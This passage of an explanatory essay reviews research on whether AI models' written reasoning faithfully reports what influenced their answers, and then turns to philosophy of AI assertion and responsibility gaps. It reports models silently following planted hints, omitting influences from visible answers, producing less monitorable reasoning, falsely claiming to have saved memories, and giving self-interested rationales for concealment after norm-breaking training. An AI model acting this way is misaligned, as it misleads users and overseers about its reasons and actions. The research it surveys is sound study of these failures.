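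In the other 3,115 cases the models followed the hint without acknowledging it. That is 30 per cent of the switched answers but only about 10 per cent of all the hinted ones. The 30 per cent is the relevant figure for someone reading the reasoning behind an answer that a hint has changed. A firm that wants to know how often unacknowledged influence will occur also needs to know how often its model follows hints.

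Faithfulness rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure Anthropic reported for it. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention, and R1 may have changed since the earlier test, but the choice of judge also affects the measured rate.

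### What counts as acknowledging a hint?

Young scored the same cases in a second way. A program first looked for telltale phrases, such as a statement that an expert believes something, and counted any match as faithful. A panel of three language models then voted on the cases without a match. The two methods gave these faithfulness rates, in per cent:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
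|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The key of an automated grader | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap is widest for the hint that cites a professor's opinion. The program only checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the professor, while Sonnet had to decide whether the conclusion depended on the professor's opinion. A model might note the opinion, write that it will work the problem out independently, and then arrive at the professor's wrong answer. Its chain of thought would then mention the hint but misdescribe how the hint affected the answer.

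The choice of method also changes how models rank. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first on the phrase method, with 98.9 per cent, but seventh when Sonnet was the judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, concludes from such results that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single number could capture. Young seems right that no single number captures it, but there could still be a fact about what influenced R1's answer. The results show only that "acknowledging" can mean several things, and researchers have to say which they are counting.

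In the insulin case, two judge models disagreed about the same transcript. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the reasoning faithful because R1 had argued for C and then cited the code when it switched answers. Claude 3 Opus, a much older model, rated it unfaithful because R1 had argued against relying on the code. Across many transcripts, the older judge's faithfulness rate for R1 was close to Anthropic's original figure, so R1's better score in later tests may partly reflect a change of judge.

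### Influences that never reach the user

The rates so far mainly concern the chain of thought, which many users never see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the chain of thought with the visible answer, using much the same data. In 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer, words related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought 55.4 per cent of the time, in both texts 32.4 per cent, in neither 11.8 per cent, and only in the answer 0.5 per cent.

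OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B followed hints in 819 of these cases. Its chains of thought contained hint-related words 93 per cent of the time, but its visible answers never did. Where such words appeared also varied with the kind of hint. When the models followed the professor's hint, the words appeared in both the chain of thought and the visible answer in 59 per cent of cases. When they used an answer that the prompt described as obtained without authorisation, the words appeared only in the chain of thought in 63 per cent of cases.

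In the first paper, Young describes this as models recognising the influence and suppressing it, which goes further than the evidence. The prompts asked for exactly one answer, so a short reply might omit the hint along with everything else. Counting words from a list is also crude, since the list included "source" and "evaluation", which can appear for unrelated reasons. Young's hypothesis about training is more modest. If developers reward only the final answer, a model may learn to leave out anything that would look suspicious in that answer and keep it in the chain of thought, where it is useful. That would explain the pattern without any intention to deceive.

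The result is a problem either way for someone who asks a deployed model for its reasons. A customer who read only the reply would have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds of these cases.

### Newer models and less obvious influences

Anthropic's safety reports on several later Claude models said that such tests no longer worked because the models had mostly stopped using hints. Redwood's rerun covered thirty models, up to Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, and every one still followed some incorrect hints, though newer Claude models did so less than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints fairly often and rarely mentioned doing so, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful.

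These results call for caution. Companies show only a summary of the newest models' reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned a hint that the summary left out. An automated research system ran the experiments, which a human had designed, and the author estimates a chance of about 85 per cent that all the basic conclusions are accurate.

All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it pointed to a wrong answer than when it pointed to the right one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after excluding questions that a model sometimes got right without help. If this holds outside the laboratory, a model's written reasoning is more likely to reveal a bad influence when it causes a wrong decision than when it leads to an acceptable one, which nobody is likely to investigate.

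Outside these tests, influences on a model's answer seldom come as a line in the question. An assistant searching a user's emails and notes, for example, may pick up her political views. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases with 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model receives material containing signs of the user's leanings. This material came either in the user's message or from a software tool. It either summarised her views or consisted of raw data, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

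When a model's answer sided with the user, Gema and colleagues checked whether its chain of thought included a decision to tailor the answer to her. Every model included this less often when the information about the user came from a tool rather than from her message, and less often when it had to infer her preference. The gap between tool and message ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points.

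Some answers would match the user's views by chance, since there were only two sides to choose from. Gema and colleagues therefore counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the material. This makes it likely, though not certain, that the user's views influenced the answers they counted. The results suggest that tests that put a hint in the question make models look more open about their influences than they will be as assistants with access to someone's files.

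Newer models do not reliably write more informative reasoning, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning false?

A chain of thought that omits a hint may still report real steps towards the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that chains of thought that failed the hint test often passed other measures of faithfulness, and in some models more than half did. Models also mentioned hints far more often when they were allowed more text or more attempts, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings.

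A network carries out many operations in parallel, and a written explanation has to pick out a few and put them in order. As *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues, an omission may therefore show only that the explanation is incomplete. That is a fair warning against treating every omission as a falsehood, but some omissions matter more than others. If a loan officer lists an applicant's income and debts but leaves out that a friend asked her to approve the loan, her explanation is incomplete and every statement in it may be true, yet we would still say that she had concealed the reason. The applicant's rivals need to know whether she would have decided differently without the friend's request, and a planted hint lets us establish the same thing about a model's answer.

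*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a hint the model never mentions may bias its reasoning a little at each step, so that it gives more weight to points on one side, rather than fixing the answer at the start. On this account, the model leaves the hint out because mentioning it wouldn't help it reach the answer. The steps would still lead to the conclusion, but a reader who checked them one by one wouldn't learn why the model took those steps and not others.

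Models seem to need their chain of thought to use a hint that requires calculation. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* reports that 11 models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but hardly ever did so when the hint required a calculation. So a chain of thought may be a better guide to a complicated plan than to a simple bias. This may reassure someone monitoring a model for sabotage, but it won't reassure a person who suspects that a model turned her down because of her name, since using a name requires no calculation.

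Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted anything. On hard mathematical problems, models sometimes take an illogical shortcut and present it as a proper proof. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models could recognise such steps by asking them to grade their own work in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged all 13 questions in which a human had confirmed an illogical shortcut. The paper takes this to suggest that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so flagging all 13 is weak evidence that it can recognise these shortcuts. Even a model that can spot an error when grading may not have noticed it while writing.

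### Changing the reasons by changing the training

If training shapes the reasons a model writes, developers should be able to change them. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Follow the Norm* with three fairly small models, LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. They selected rules about fairness and cheating from a public collection of everyday moral rules, drawn largely from Reddit. They trained one copy of each model on the selected rules and another on norm-breaking versions, which GPT-5 mini had written by reversing them.

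The models then faced 100 variations on two dilemmas. In one, a personal assistant discovers that the user is hiding something from a partner, such as a debt or an addiction. In the other, an administrator finds that an unqualified candidate was selected because of favouritism. Each model had to choose whether to conceal or reveal the information and give a rationale. Two researchers, who didn't know which version had written each rationale, sorted a sample of them by the main reason given, such as a safety rule, a moral principle or self-interest.

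Without special instructions, 40 per cent of the original LLaMA's rationales appealed to safety rules and another 40 per cent to moral principles. After norm-breaking training, 85 per cent appealed to self-interest, typically to protecting a reputation or avoiding a backlash. The figure for Pixtral was about 65 per cent, though Pixtral often wrote incoherent answers. Qwen's rationales also shifted towards self-interest, but about 70 per cent still appealed to moral principles.

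Instructions could affect the models' rationales as much as training did. All three versions of LLaMA gave moral rationales every time when told to be honest and fair, even the one trained to break norms. When told the opposite, the original LLaMA gave self-interested rationales 85 per cent of the time (17 of 20). These percentages are rough, because the researchers read only 20 rationales for each combination of training and instructions.

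LLaMA may have learned self-interested language, along with a way of choosing, from the norm-breaking examples it was trained on, so its rationales don't establish that the training made it selfish. Nobody tested whether the risk to a reputation affected the choice, for instance by removing that risk from the dilemma. The paper is also unclear about which choice was the safe one. In the design, keeping the secret is the safety goal, but in the results, concealment is the sign of misalignment. The rationales did change, but this inconsistency makes it hard to say whether conduct got better or worse.

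Nguyen and colleagues accept that a rationale may not show what went on in the model. They propose treating it as an account in Bovens's sense, given by an actor to a forum, with the model as a "proxy actor" that bears no blame. An investigator could then trace any self-serving phrases in the rationale back to the training data or the instructions, and to whoever chose them. This seems a good use for rationales. If a bank's assistant begins to justify hiding fees as a way to protect the bank's reputation, someone should look at what the bank trained it on. The investigator would learn where the language came from, but would need a further test to learn why the assistant hid the fees.

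Training models to break norms also made their rationales explicit and consistent. One LLaMA version recommended reporting that an investigation into favouritism had found no problems. Its rationale was that this would maintain confidentiality and avoid damage to the company. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such an account is harder to contest than a muddled one. A reader who judged the model by how well it argued could trust it more after this training than before.

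A norm can also influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks in which models were supposed to stick to a source, including sources that clashed with their safety training. GPT-4o often departed from the task without mentioning it in its reasoning, which discussed the document's structure instead. Claude Sonnet was supposed to follow the material but assessed whether it was safe. Its reasoning looked responsible, and a reader who hadn't seen the original instruction couldn't have noticed the substitution. The unacknowledged influence in these cases was a norm the developers wanted the models to have. A model may therefore be sensitive to a norm that its reasoning omits, so we can't establish norm sensitivity by looking for norms in the text.

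### Can a model report on its own workings?

An explanation written after the answer could still be accurate if the model had some access to what happened inside it. Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, has looked for such access. In 2025, he and his colleagues found reason to doubt that models have it when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When they asked how it had got 95, the model instead gave the usual explanation, that it had added the ones and carried the one, as children learn at school.

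Later that year Lindsey tested models more directly. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a network, added it while the model was working on something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable settings. It almost never reported a thought when he had injected nothing. The model couldn't have got the right word from the conversation, so its correct reports depended on its internal state.

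In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model was apparently checking the word against a record of its earlier activity, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. But the reasons it gave were false, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

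These abilities were unreliable and appeared under very artificial conditions. Recognising a strong foreign signal is also easier than identifying which of many ordinary influences led to a decision. Lindsey's results show that some models can sometimes report on their internal states, but give us little reason to believe a particular model's explanation of why it refused a caller.

### People misreport their reasons too

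People's explanations of their own conduct can be just as wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position could have mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then handed them the photograph of the other face without telling them. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had actually rejected.

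We can't dismiss a model's reasons merely because they are sometimes wrong about what caused its conduct, or we would have to dismiss our own. Lindsey's experiment with the inserted word looks very much like the one with the photographs. In the stockings experiment, the position of the pair was also a kind of planted hint, as the professor was.

The comparison with the shoppers is weaker for what models write before they answer. The shoppers explained their choices afterwards, and presumably had no thought about position to report. In more than half of Young's cases, the chain of thought contained words related to the hint but the answer did not. This is more like someone who writes "the boss wants B" in her notes and leaves it out of her report, though we have no good evidence that the model meant to conceal anything.

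Developers have far more control over a model's explanations than anyone has over a person's. Parents and teachers train children to give acceptable reasons, but a company can train a model on thousands of examples until its explanations sound the way the company wants. This training can make the explanations more convincing without making them more accurate. Even an accurate explanation might not commit the model or anyone else to anything.

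It is easier to test what influences a model's decision than what influences a person's. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't send the same shopper back to a rearranged table with no memory of her first choice. A company can give its model the same request a hundred times with one detail changed, and see how often the answer changes. If a caller suspects that the model refused her because of her foreign name, the company can run her request again under other names. The result would be better evidence of why the model refused her than any explanation the model wrote.

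## Would giving reasons make a system answerable?

Accurate written reasons would not be enough to make a model answerable, even if they were always accurate and nobody had to rerun requests to find out what had produced an answer. A thermostat could give an accurate reason on a small screen reading "heating on because the room is below 19 degrees", but a tenant who thought 19 degrees too low would still complain to the landlord. To be answerable, the thermostat would have to be the right party to receive her complaint, and its reply would have to bind it to something.

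The American philosopher Robert Brandom developed an account, chiefly in *Making It Explicit* (1994), of the commitments a speaker takes on by saying something. Much of the dispute about whether chatbots can answer for what they say uses his terms.

### Keeping score

On Brandom's account, to assert something is to undertake a commitment. If a railway clerk tells a cyclist that she can't bring her bicycle on the 17:40 because the weekday ban on bicycles lasts until 18:30, the clerk is committed to what she said and to what follows from it, including that the 18:00 is closed to bicycles too. The clerk also has to back up what she said if someone challenges it. The cyclist may rely on the clerk's word. If a friend asks how she knows about the ban, she can say that the clerk told her and leave the clerk to defend it.

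A speaker is entitled to a claim when she has the right to make it, perhaps because she has read the timetable. People usually assume that others are entitled to their claims until someone gives a reason for doubt. Everyone in a conversation keeps track of what the others are committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping, and there is no official score. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) explains that, on this view, understanding an assertion means tracking its consequences and assessing whether the speaker was entitled to it.

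Now the cyclist shows the clerk the new timetable, in which the ban ends at 17:30. Unless the clerk can defend her claim, she loses her entitlement to it. She has to withdraw it, along with anything she said about the 18:00, and perhaps call back the previous customer. If she tells the next customer the same thing, the cyclist can object that she has just admitted it was wrong. After enough such lapses, her word will no longer give people a reason to believe what she says, and they will check the timetable themselves instead of asking her.

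Not everyone explains assertion this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates normative accounts, which treat norms as essential to assertion, from descriptive ones. On a descriptive account that equates asserting with expressing a belief, for example, we would have to settle whether chatbots have beliefs. *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* rejects an early version of Brandom's account but keeps the idea of commitment, which it explains as an obligation to ensure that what one says is true. A clerk can meet that obligation by checking the timetable before she speaks. The railway seems better placed than its chatbot to meet it, since staff can check the chatbot's answers against the timetable and correct its sources.

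### The same conversation with a chatbot

Suppose the railway replaces the clerk with a chatbot. It tells the cyclist that she can't take the 17:40 because the bicycle ban lasts until 18:30. That rule is outdated, but the chatbot did rely on it, so its explanation of the refusal is accurate. The cyclist can treat its words just as she treated the clerk's. Brandom contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot reacts to the right objects but doesn't know that whatever is red is also coloured. The chatbot does much better. If asked, it will usually say that the 18:00 is closed to bicycles as well.

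When the cyclist objects that the ban ends at 17:30, the chatbot can respond to her point, and she can judge whether its response is good. It then apologises, withdraws the claim, and gives the right answer about the 18:00 for the rest of the conversation. Anyone judging it by this conversation alone would find no problem.

Ten minutes later, another cyclist asks about the 17:40, and the chatbot tells him that the ban lasts until 18:30. Nothing in the new conversation conflicts with this, and he cannot know that the chatbot has already withdrawn that claim. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton describes a similar case, in which a chatbot apologises for saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia but may say it again once the conversation resets. Leighton concludes from this that no genuine revision occurred.

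The repetition shows that nobody can hold the chatbot to its withdrawal, but not whether the chatbot had a commitment to withdraw in the first place. A clerk with severe amnesia might mean his apology and still repeat the error to the next customer. We would say that he couldn't do the job, but not that he had failed to see his mistake. The two cyclists might also have been talking to the chatbot at the same time, since one trained model can hold thousands of conversations at once. If one clerk admits an error while a colleague at the next window repeats it, the first clerk's admission is still real, and the fault lies with the office for not passing corrections on.

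### Can standing depend on position alone?

Fenoglio, who works in the computer science department at University College London, thinks it never had one. He calls exchanges between people and language models asymmetric communication, and defines them by three conditions:

- Only the person who receives an output enforces standards of correctness.
- Only human participants bear commitments and accountability.
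- An output's practical standing depends entirely on whether people take it up.

Fenoglio builds on Esposito's account of communication and uses Brandom to explain why some outputs count as justified and others don't, which Esposito's account did not explain. He holds that the three conditions apply to any model, however capable, though people are more likely to forget them when a model is more fluent.

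The third condition is hard to reconcile with *Quoine*, where the programs' orders became binding contracts before anyone had read them. Fenoglio writes that an exchange between computers may have effects but has no communicative standing if no human ever takes it up. He could reply that the traders took up the orders in advance by accepting the trading platform's terms. That seems right, but it means the standing comes from the rules of a practice and doesn't depend on any particular reader.

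The first condition combines the ability to keep score with the authority to hold others to it. A chatbot has some of the ability, since it can notice that a user has contradicted herself and tell her so, and researchers can test how reliably it does this. But only the human has the authority. The user doesn't owe the chatbot a correction, and nobody will think less of her if she ignores it.

This is close to what Fenoglio means when he calls his criterion "not behavioral but positional". To undertake a commitment, a speaker must have a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction her, and where she bears the consequences of losing her entitlements. He acknowledges that no evidence about behaviour could satisfy this criterion, and says he intended that.

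Fenoglio's view is open to evidence about the practice around a chatbot, though not to evidence about the machine alone. Plenty of ordinary facts about people also depend on their position. A superb driver whose licence has expired drives no differently from one whose licence is valid, so we would have to check the register to find out. Evidence about a chatbot's position would likewise come from the people around it. We could ask whether they address complaints to it, whether its replies settle those complaints, and whether anything happens to it when its replies fail to.

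Driving well doesn't make someone a licensed driver, but it is the main reason for giving them a licence. Fenoglio leaves open whether AI systems could gain standing within future institutions, and rules out only that a machine could cross the line "from its own side". But he doesn't say what a system would have to do to give an institution good reason to admit it. Tests of norm sensitivity could matter a great deal to that decision.

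Some of his claims about current models are about more than position. He claims that training on human feedback can't give a model people's reasons for preferring one answer to another, because there is "nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". That is a claim about what a network contains, and researchers who study networks could find evidence against it. Such evidence is relevant to his case unless only position matters.

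### Responding to a norm and owning it

Leighton gives chatbots more credit, arguing that they respond to norms but do not own them. A system responds to norms if it adjusts its output to standards of grammar, relevance and accuracy, including when a user corrects it. This is a looser standard than norm sensitivity as defined here, since the apology to the first cyclist would meet it. To own a norm, a speaker must recognise her statements as her own commitments, admit when the evidence goes against them, understand the reasons she gives as a defence of them, and bear the consequences.

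On this view a chatbot's statements can function as claims in a conversation, but the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy and use it. The second cyclist can rely on the chatbot's answer and draw conclusions from it without the chatbot owing him anything.

Leighton denies that written reasoning or memory closes the gap. A model may reason its way to one answer to a dilemma and then, in a new conversation, to the opposite answer, with no pressure to reconcile the two. If it has stored the first answer, it can look it up, but looking something up is different from being bound by it. (A clerk can read out a former colleague's email without standing by a word of it.)

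This is a good distinction, but part of it can be tested. Researchers could show a model its earlier conclusion next to the conflicting one, see whether it defends, revises or withdraws either, and then check whether the outcome governs what it does a week later. Leighton says the gap is conceptual and that better training won't overcome it, but also says the argument concerns current systems, not what artificial systems could ever achieve. The more modest claim is easier to defend, because training can close some conceptual gaps, such as the one between a learner and a qualified driver.

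*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them. Participants treat norms as reasons that they can ask for, offer and dispute. If someone calls a leopard a tiger, a friend can point out that tigers have stripes, and the speaker can ask who decided that the word must be used that way. Such exchanges are common. One study Schlangen cites found that people try to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. Sometimes a court has to settle the dispute, as when the US Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit.

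Schlangen had in mind the systems of 2022, such as programs that caption images, which could take little or no part in these exchanges. He thought a system would come closer if it could keep a consistent set of norms, use them to explain itself and react to corrections. Today's chatbots do some of this, since they can ask what a user meant, cite a rule and argue about whether it applies. He also argued that a system can't "suffer the consequences" of what it says, so the organisation that deploys it has to take on the commitments, and this argument has held up better.

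*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) raises other doubts by applying the theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to chatbots. Habermas held that people who speak to reach an understanding implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right by the norms they share with their listeners, and that they mean it. When the chatbot tells the cyclist that she is right and that it is sorry, she can check the first part against the timetable. Whether it is right for the chatbot to say so depends on its relations with other people, and whether the apology is sincere depends on whether it has some regret. Monti argues that chatbots lack the relations to the natural, social and inner worlds that would support such claims, and that they perform communication without being fully competent at it. Better explanations, such as showing the sources for an answer,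 would bring them closer to competence, but he thinks they would still be unable to reflect on their own claims.

Monti also points out that if developers ban a word, a chatbot can't use the word, or contest or revise the ban. He may underrate current models, because many of them will write a good case against a rule if a user asks for one. But nobody has to reply to that case, or change the rule if the case is sound. A clerk who thinks the bicycle ban is pointless can't lift it either, but she can raise it with her manager or her union, and they owe her some kind of answer. She takes part in a practice of mutual accountability, which depends on the railway and its staff rather than on her skill at arguing.

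### Who makes the claim?

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) ask whether a chatbot makes assertions and set two requirements for doing so. Its outputs must have the function of describing something, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, but one that developers have also trained to be correct, or to stick to its sources, may meet it. They argue that such a model still fails the second requirement, which they derive from the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

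They allow that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy. The railway would then be telling cyclists about the ban through its chatbot, much as it might through a notice on the platform. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that people can't make sense of talking to a chatbot unless they attribute the commitments to the chatbot itself. This fits the conversation. When the cyclist complains "You just told me the opposite", she means the chatbot, and it would be odd if she meant the railway's board. But if she misses a train because of the error, she will claim compensation from the railway. Although she needs to treat the chatbot as a speaker to follow what it says, she still needs the railway to put things right.

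Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, argue that we should take seriously the idea that some chatbot outputs are assertions, but they also find the objections weighty. The cyclist's two attitudes may explain why both sides seem partly right. There would be a strong case that the chatbot makes assertions if that required only a role in the conversation, but if it also requires someone who can be penalized for a false statement, the railway is the better candidate.

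### What would have to change

The bicycle conversation and the objections to it suggest four conditions that a system would have to meet to leave the category of things that matter to a practice without being answerable in it:

1. Its reasons guide its conduct, so that it acts differently once someone has shown that a reason was bad.
2. Corrections last, and reach every case they bear on.
3. It persists as one identifiable speaker, so that people can trace its earlier statements to it.
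4. Failing to justify itself has consequences that matter to it.

Current models meet the first condition only in part. The tests of faithfulness showed that they often leave out what influenced their answers, but a good objection frequently changes those answers within a conversation. To make reasons easier to contest, Jülich (2026) proposes in *Upholding Epistemic Agency* that a system in high-stakes areas could assert or deny something only if it supplied a certificate of its entitlement to do so, which the public could inspect and challenge. Otherwise it would have to answer that the matter was undetermined. The railway's chatbot would have to show the page of the timetable it relied on, and the cyclist would see that the page was out of date. This would help her whether or not the chatbot counts as a speaker, although somebody would still have to hear her challenge.

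Memory may not satisfy the second condition, because a model can promise to remember something without having any way to do so. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to requests that outlast a conversation, such as a request to remember an allergy for next time. They call a promise empty if nothing in the system's tools or set-up could carry it out. Four small open-weight models, acting as a general assistant, received 293 such requests. When the models had no tools and no information about what would persist, they made an empty promise in 37 per cent of their responses and claimed to have done something they hadn't in another 9 per cent. These failures were most common when the request was to remember something, occurring in 82 per cent of responses across the general assistant and a customer-service version.

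In another version of the test, the small models could save notes to a memory that lasted between conversations. In about 10 per cent of their responses as a general assistant, they claimed to have saved something when they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, never did this in 5,860 responses. Its failure rate without tools was only 4 per cent, mostly because it said openly what it couldn't do. These figures need some caution because Sol judged all the responses, including its own, and people who checked a sample of the small models' responses found that it had been too quick to call some of them failures. Still, when a model ends an apology with "I'll remember that", it may have no way to do so, and the user usually can't tell.

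Tang and colleagues checked only whether a model had called the right tool, not whether it saved the right thing or acted on it later. Even a perfect note might not help the second cyclist, because assistants with memory usually keep a separate memory for each user. The railway could let its chatbot share corrections between users, but then anyone could teach it false ones, and somebody would have to decide whose corrections to accept. So memory can preserve a correction for one person, but applying it to everyone depends on how the railway handles complaints.

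The third condition also has a technical part and a social one. A system with memory may have a record of what it told a particular user, but the railway can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the chatbot's name. Companies survive a complete change of staff because the law registers them and holds them to their earlier contracts. Engineers could attach a public record of past statements to a chatbot's name. People would need a law, or at least a settled custom, to make later models under that name answer for the record.

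Some legal scholars think the law could create such a position. LawAI, a research institute, observes that the law now imposes duties on persons, so saying an AI agent should obey the law is rather like saying a cow should. The institute proposes treating AI agents as "legal actors" without making them persons. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply described someone's inner state, because courts often infer or impute it to allocate blame or manage risk. If they are right, a court could attribute intent to an AI agent before anyone had settled what goes on inside it. But that attribution alone wouldn't give the agent a past it could be held to, or anything to lose.

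Consequences can already change what models do, as the penalties in the café did. Brandom's own kind of sanction, the loss of entitlement, doesn't require pain either. The railway could stop its chatbot from answering questions about bicycles after enough successful complaints. Such a restriction would matter to the clerk, who has a reputation and a job she wants to keep, but it is harder to say that it would matter to the chatbot. A company has no feelings, but it has assets and plans that a fine can set back. The chatbot has nothing comparable, with or without memory. An AI agent that ran for years with a budget and long-term projects might lose something as a company does, if the law let it hold the budget. The law can't settle whether anything could matter to the agent as the job matters to the clerk, because that depends on the agent's inner life.

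Even if a system met all four conditions, people would still have to accept it as a party that could answer to them, and they might have good reason to refuse. Suppose the railway gave its chatbot a compensation fund and told passengers to claim from it. The chatbot would then have something to lose, but passengers might be able to recover only what was left in the fund.

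## If the system cannot be blamed, is anyone to blame?

A compensation fund could pay for a stranded passenger's taxi, but the payment would not settle whether anyone had done wrong. Perhaps nobody did, if the railway chose and tested its chatbot sensibly and nobody could have expected the error. A harm leaves a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be responsible for it, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems create such gaps and how much the gaps would matter.

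### Three careful parties and a broken hip

In an invented case, a care home uses a low, wheeled robot that carries meals and laundry and keeps learning which routes are quickest at which hours. Its developer limited it to walking pace, made it stop for obstacles, tested it in other homes and warned in the manual that its routes would change. The home tried it out for a month before letting it near residents, and a manager reads its logs every week.

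One afternoon a care assistant sends the robot to the kitchen with the usual command. Builders have closed a door that week, and the robot has learned that a back passage is nearly always empty at that time of day. It enters the passage as a resident comes out of a side room. The robot stops, as it should, but she doesn't see it, falls over it and breaks her hip.

Her daughter wants to know who is to blame. The developer could not have known about the builders. The manager had read the logs four days earlier, when the robot was still using the main corridor. The care assistant chose the robot's destination but not its route.

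Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that such cases would become more and more common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator how it will behave, which gives her control. If the machine behaves differently, the fault lies with the manufacturer.
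3. A machine that goes on learning while it works changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings that nobody can fully predict.
4. People often can't supervise it closely enough to make up for this, because it works too fast, has information they lack, or operates where no expert is available.
5. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator controls some of what it does, and it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for it.

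A candle illustrates the second step. Someone who burns her house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias illustrates the third step with an imaginary lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall. But the lift learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how it works, not defects that a better engineer would have removed.

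The argument is too quick, because people can be to blame for running a risk even if they didn't foresee the particular accident. Nobody foresaw that the robot would be in that passage at that moment, but the developer and the home both knew that a robot which changes its routes will sometimes turn up where people don't expect it. Matthias answers in a footnote that a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. But a man who fires a gun into a wood is to blame if he hits someone, even if he had no idea who was there. If the robot was too dangerous for a care home, or its developer hid the danger, someone is to blame for exposing the residents to it. There is a responsibility gap only if the people involved knew the risk, disclosed it and were reasonable to run it.

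Accidents like that also happen without learning machines. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it down a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. The resident might have fallen over a trolley that a careful porter was pushing through the passage, and her daughter might have accepted that as bad luck. The robot makes the accident harder to accept because something selected the passage, and we are used to holding somebody responsible for a selection.

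Matthias's argument also only partly applies to current systems. Most chatbots do not keep adjusting their networks while they talk to customers, so they do not learn during use as the lift does. But their developers still can't predict every answer, and Matthias already pointed out that engineers mostly have to test a neural network from outside because they can't read it like a program.

### Wanting someone to punish

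Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates compensation from punishment. A person who sues for an injury usually has to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it, and a robot's learned behaviour may not have been foreseeable. But the law can also make a firm pay without proof of fault, make one party pay for what another did, or set up an insurance fund, so Danaher thinks lawmakers can close the compensation gap.

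He is more worried about a retribution gap, which he derives in six steps:

1. When an agent causes a serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment, either the agent itself or whoever was responsible for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or the people who made them.
4. In many cases neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it. The robots lack the necessary mental capacities, and the makers neither intended the harm nor were reckless or grossly negligent about it.
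5. If people look for someone who deserves punishment and there is nobody, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the growing use of robots will create such gaps.

The evidence for the first step is fairly strong. Danaher cites experiments in which people punished others for breaking a group's norms even at a cost to themselves. The psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley found that people tend to punish according to what a wrongdoer deserves, even when they say they favour deterrence. After the financial crisis of 2008, fines for banks didn't satisfy the many people who wanted individual bankers punished.

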